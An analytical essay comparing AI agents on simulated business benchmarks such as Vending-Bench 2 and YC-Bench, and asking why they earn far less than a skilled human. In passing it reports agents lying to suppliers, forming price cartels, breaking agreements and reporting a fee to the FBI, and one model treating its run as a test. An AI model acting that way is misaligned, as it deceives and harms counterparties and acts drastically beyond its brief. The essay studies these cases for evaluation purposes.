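*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a vending machine by doing tasks that are easy by design. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. It can see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and save unlimited notes. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

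Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218 in cash and goods over five runs. But only three of those runs made money, and the worst ended with $476 and no sales. One person who had never seen the simulation played it for five hours and finished with $844, which was higher than the averages of seven of the nine models.

Every model had runs that broke down, usually because of the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gives a delivery date, and the agent tries to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods arrive. A person would check again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

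Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. The correlation between the day each model stopped selling and the day its context window filled was only 0.167, which they took as evidence against that explanation. But the figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its window was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Two other results are stronger evidence against that explanation. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. A full context window therefore probably wasn't the main cause, at least for the better models.

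### From $5,500 to $16,500

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. It again starts with $500, but now has a full simulated year, and only the money in its bank account at the end counts. These are the best averages at different times:

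| Date | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the Gemini 4 Carbon figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

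Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance when running a vending machine alone, but some press reports attach the figure to a different test. Vending Times gives it as the result of the Arena, where several agents compete, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also describes a year of competitive operation. Because the figure comes from the solo test, the agreements that Opus 5 broke in the Arena can't have contributed to it.

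Today's best agents turn $500 into more than $16,000, which would have looked remarkable in early 2025. Their runs also vary much less than those of earlier agents. Andon Labs reports a margin of ±$1,074 on Astra's average, while two of Sonnet's five runs in 2025 lost money.

The result is less impressive compared with what a good shopkeeper might do. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 26% of that. The best agent in MerchantBench did about as well, reaching 27% of the human average, but that average comes from people who actually played rather than from an estimate.

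Progress at running the vending machine has also been slower than progress in time horizons. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, and it rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take another 57 months to reach $63,000. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would double almost 16 times in the same period. Neither trend is likely to last that long, but they suggest that much longer horizons have so far brought only moderate gains at the vending machine.

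### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more complicated business. The agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it can't replace. It accepts contracts, assigns people to them and tries to meet the deadlines. About a third of the clients are dishonest, and the work on their contracts at least triples once the agent accepts. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a page of notes it can rewrite.

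He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. On average, two more made a profit and the other seven lost money. He and colleagues point out that many of these models score about the same on standard benchmarks.

Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. They are fairly easy to identify, because one command lists how many of each client's contracts succeeded and failed. The instructions told every agent that some clients were unreliable and that it should check this list. Yet in two thirds of the runs, the agent's notes didn't name any client to avoid, and half of the models accepted dishonest contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random.

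Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on too many contracts at once, even after writing itself a rule against it. To see whether a contract is feasible, an agent divides the amount of work by what its employees do in an hour. A team that does 40 units an hour can finish an 800-unit contract in 20 hours, but if it works on four of them at once, each takes 80 hours. In one run, Sonnet wrote the correct formula in its notes on turn 7, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run it had an average of seven open at once, and 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them.

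The instructions partly caused this, since they told agents to run several contracts at once when possible. But they also warned that employees would have to split their time, and every other model averaged 2.5 open contracts or fewer.

Grok 4.20 also identified a problem and then handled it badly. It wrote in its notes that the money would last only one more month. Later, with six days of money left, it took a contract from a client whose previous contracts had all failed.

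Models that wrote notes more often generally ended with more funds. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.65, similar to the one for note use in E-Commerce Bench, the simulated year of online trading. Sonnet is an exception, as it wrote notes at the third-highest rate but lost money on average. Seeing more history didn't reliably help. When He and colleagues let four models see up to 50 turns, all four did best with 20 or 30.

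### Do the same models win?

Over a year or more, skill at short tasks and success in these roles have risen together. The record balance in Vending-Bench 2 tripled between November 2025 and November 2026, while the longest time horizons METR measured rose from under five hours to about a work week. But nearly everything about the models improved in that time, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

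Comparing models of about the same age is more informative. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on a coding index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar games. At the vending machine, Opus 5 earned only 16% more than Sol, and their margins of error overlap. That gap is close to what the coding scores would suggest and much smaller than the game scores would suggest.

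Scores on short tasks can also wrongly predict which model will do better in a longer role. *Claude Opus 4.8 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) notes that Anthropic called Opus 4.8 "a modest but tangible improvement" over Opus 4.7 when it released the model. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, but made nearly twice as much in E-Commerce Bench.

So two simulated shops can rank the same models very differently. Five models have both a published place in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2 in September and a result in E-Commerce Bench:

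| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | E-Commerce Bench (¥ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 259 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 1,431 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 301 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 258 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 702 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. With only five models, all fairly strong, that could easily be chance, and adding weak models would probably make the rankings look more alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, hardly used its notes in either YC-Bench or E-Commerce Bench, and went bankrupt in two of three runs in YC-Bench and two of five in E-Commerce Bench. Still, among good models, knowing which one runs a vending machine best doesn't seem to help much in choosing one for an online store, and a coding test would probably not help more.

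### Better behaved and poorer

A model's balance also depends on which tactics it uses to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had deceived others and formed price cartels. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of deception.

Honesty can raise an agent's costs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later test in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched that price. An honest agent would have needed another way to get the 26% saving. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lies could explain some of that difference.

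Most of what Andon Labs lists looks like poor work, though. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and kept overlapping notes with names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. Less price-fixing also can't explain its low balance in the single-player version, which has no competitors. And GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, held the record in September.

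Andon Labs was surprised by Opus 4.8's result and ran it again with less reasoning before each action. It did better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. In the first run, at the maximum setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the harness condensed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the model forget things sooner. In E-Commerce Bench, GLM 5.2 similarly averaged ¥301,000 at its high setting and ¥115,000 at its maximum, though with five runs each, that difference might be chance. The two cases suggest that longer reasoning, which usually helps with a single hard problem, may do harm in a job that lasts a year.

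### Three explanations for the shortfall

Why do agents with such long horizons still earn so much less than a good shopkeeper might? There are three main possibilities:

1. They fail at short jobs more often than a long 50% horizon suggests.
2. Their skill at software doesn't carry over to buying and selling.
3. Running a shop takes something that none of its jobs contains.

The decomposition argument is that an agent that can do each short task in a role can do the whole role. It would be refuted if the role also required something that none of the tasks do. An agent that fails because its work is unreliable or its commercial skill is poor would not refute it, because the argument applies only to agents that can do the tasks.

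An unreliable agent could do some damage. If all 4,380 of the kitchenware shop's yearly jobs took ten minutes, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail at about 32 if its hazard rate stayed constant during each job, and about 193 if the rate fell. A shop can survive 193 late replies to customers, but 193 wrong orders would probably put it out of business.

General unreliability doesn't seem to be the whole problem, however. If it were, the most reliable model should do best in every shop, but the two columns in the table look nothing like that. Unreliability also doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 did better when it reasoned less.

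There is better evidence for weak commercial skill. METR's results for screen work show that horizons can be far shorter outside software. Agents in these simulations use text commands instead of clicking, so the screen-work result doesn't apply to them directly, but their horizon for bargaining may also be shorter. Andon Labs reports that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 all stay active at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices. A single negotiation is a bounded task, so an agent that overpays is bad at one of the short tasks that make up the job. Testing the negotiations separately could measure this.

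The clearest sign that a role requires more than skill at short tasks is that agents sometimes don't do tasks they are able to do. Sonnet 4.6 worked out how to check a contract and then accepted four contracts without checking them. In EnterpriseArena, the simulated lending company, most models rarely closed the books, although doing so took only one command. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which has agents run a fictional startup for 500 days, also concludes that current models are good at short, isolated tasks but struggle to combine their skills over time.

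A defender of the decomposition argument can reply that deciding when to check a contract is itself a short task, and that Sonnet was bad at it. That reply is fair if someone tests the task separately. Otherwise, people could explain any failure in a role by inventing a task the agent must have failed, and no result could count against the argument. If an agent makes each decision well when given that decision alone, with accurate records, but still runs the business badly, then the difficulty is in sustaining the role.

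YC-Bench comes close to this kind of evidence, since Sonnet could see the right rule on the turn when it broke it. But YC-Bench didn't test a fresh copy of the model on the same decision, and a fresh copy might also have taken all four contracts because the instructions encouraged taking several. Most likely, poor buying accounts for much of the difference between the strongest vending agents, while the weaker startups failed largely because the agents didn't use what they knew. All three explanations probably account for some of the shortfall from $63,000, but nobody has measured how much.

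### What a simulated year leaves out

In the original Vending-Bench, formulas determine how much simulated customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a number for how strongly sales react to its price. The simulation adjusts the resulting sales for the weekday, the season and the weather.

According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled reading about these numbers in the paper on the test and spent the year suspecting it was taking an exam. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, paid about 40% more for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs says its caution explains only part of this result. But a model that thinks the whole market is staged may run a real shop quite differently, either better or worse.

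The businesses are also simpler than real ones. In YC-Bench, nobody can quit or join, and the agent is given exact figures for how much work each contract involves and how fast each employee works. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test of how performance changes as a business grows, notes that most earlier simulations of physical retail cover a single supermarket or a single machine.

In other ways, simulations may be too harsh. Few real startups have a third of their clients secretly tripling the work, as the simulated one does. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that its employer will not help, whereas Andon Labs' staff stepped in when the agents running its shop and café got into trouble. A low balance in a simulation may therefore underestimate how well an agent would do in an easier market with a person to call for help.

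Real customers and colleagues are also much less predictable than formulas. In December 2025, Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal had one agent run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another act as the kiosk's chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.
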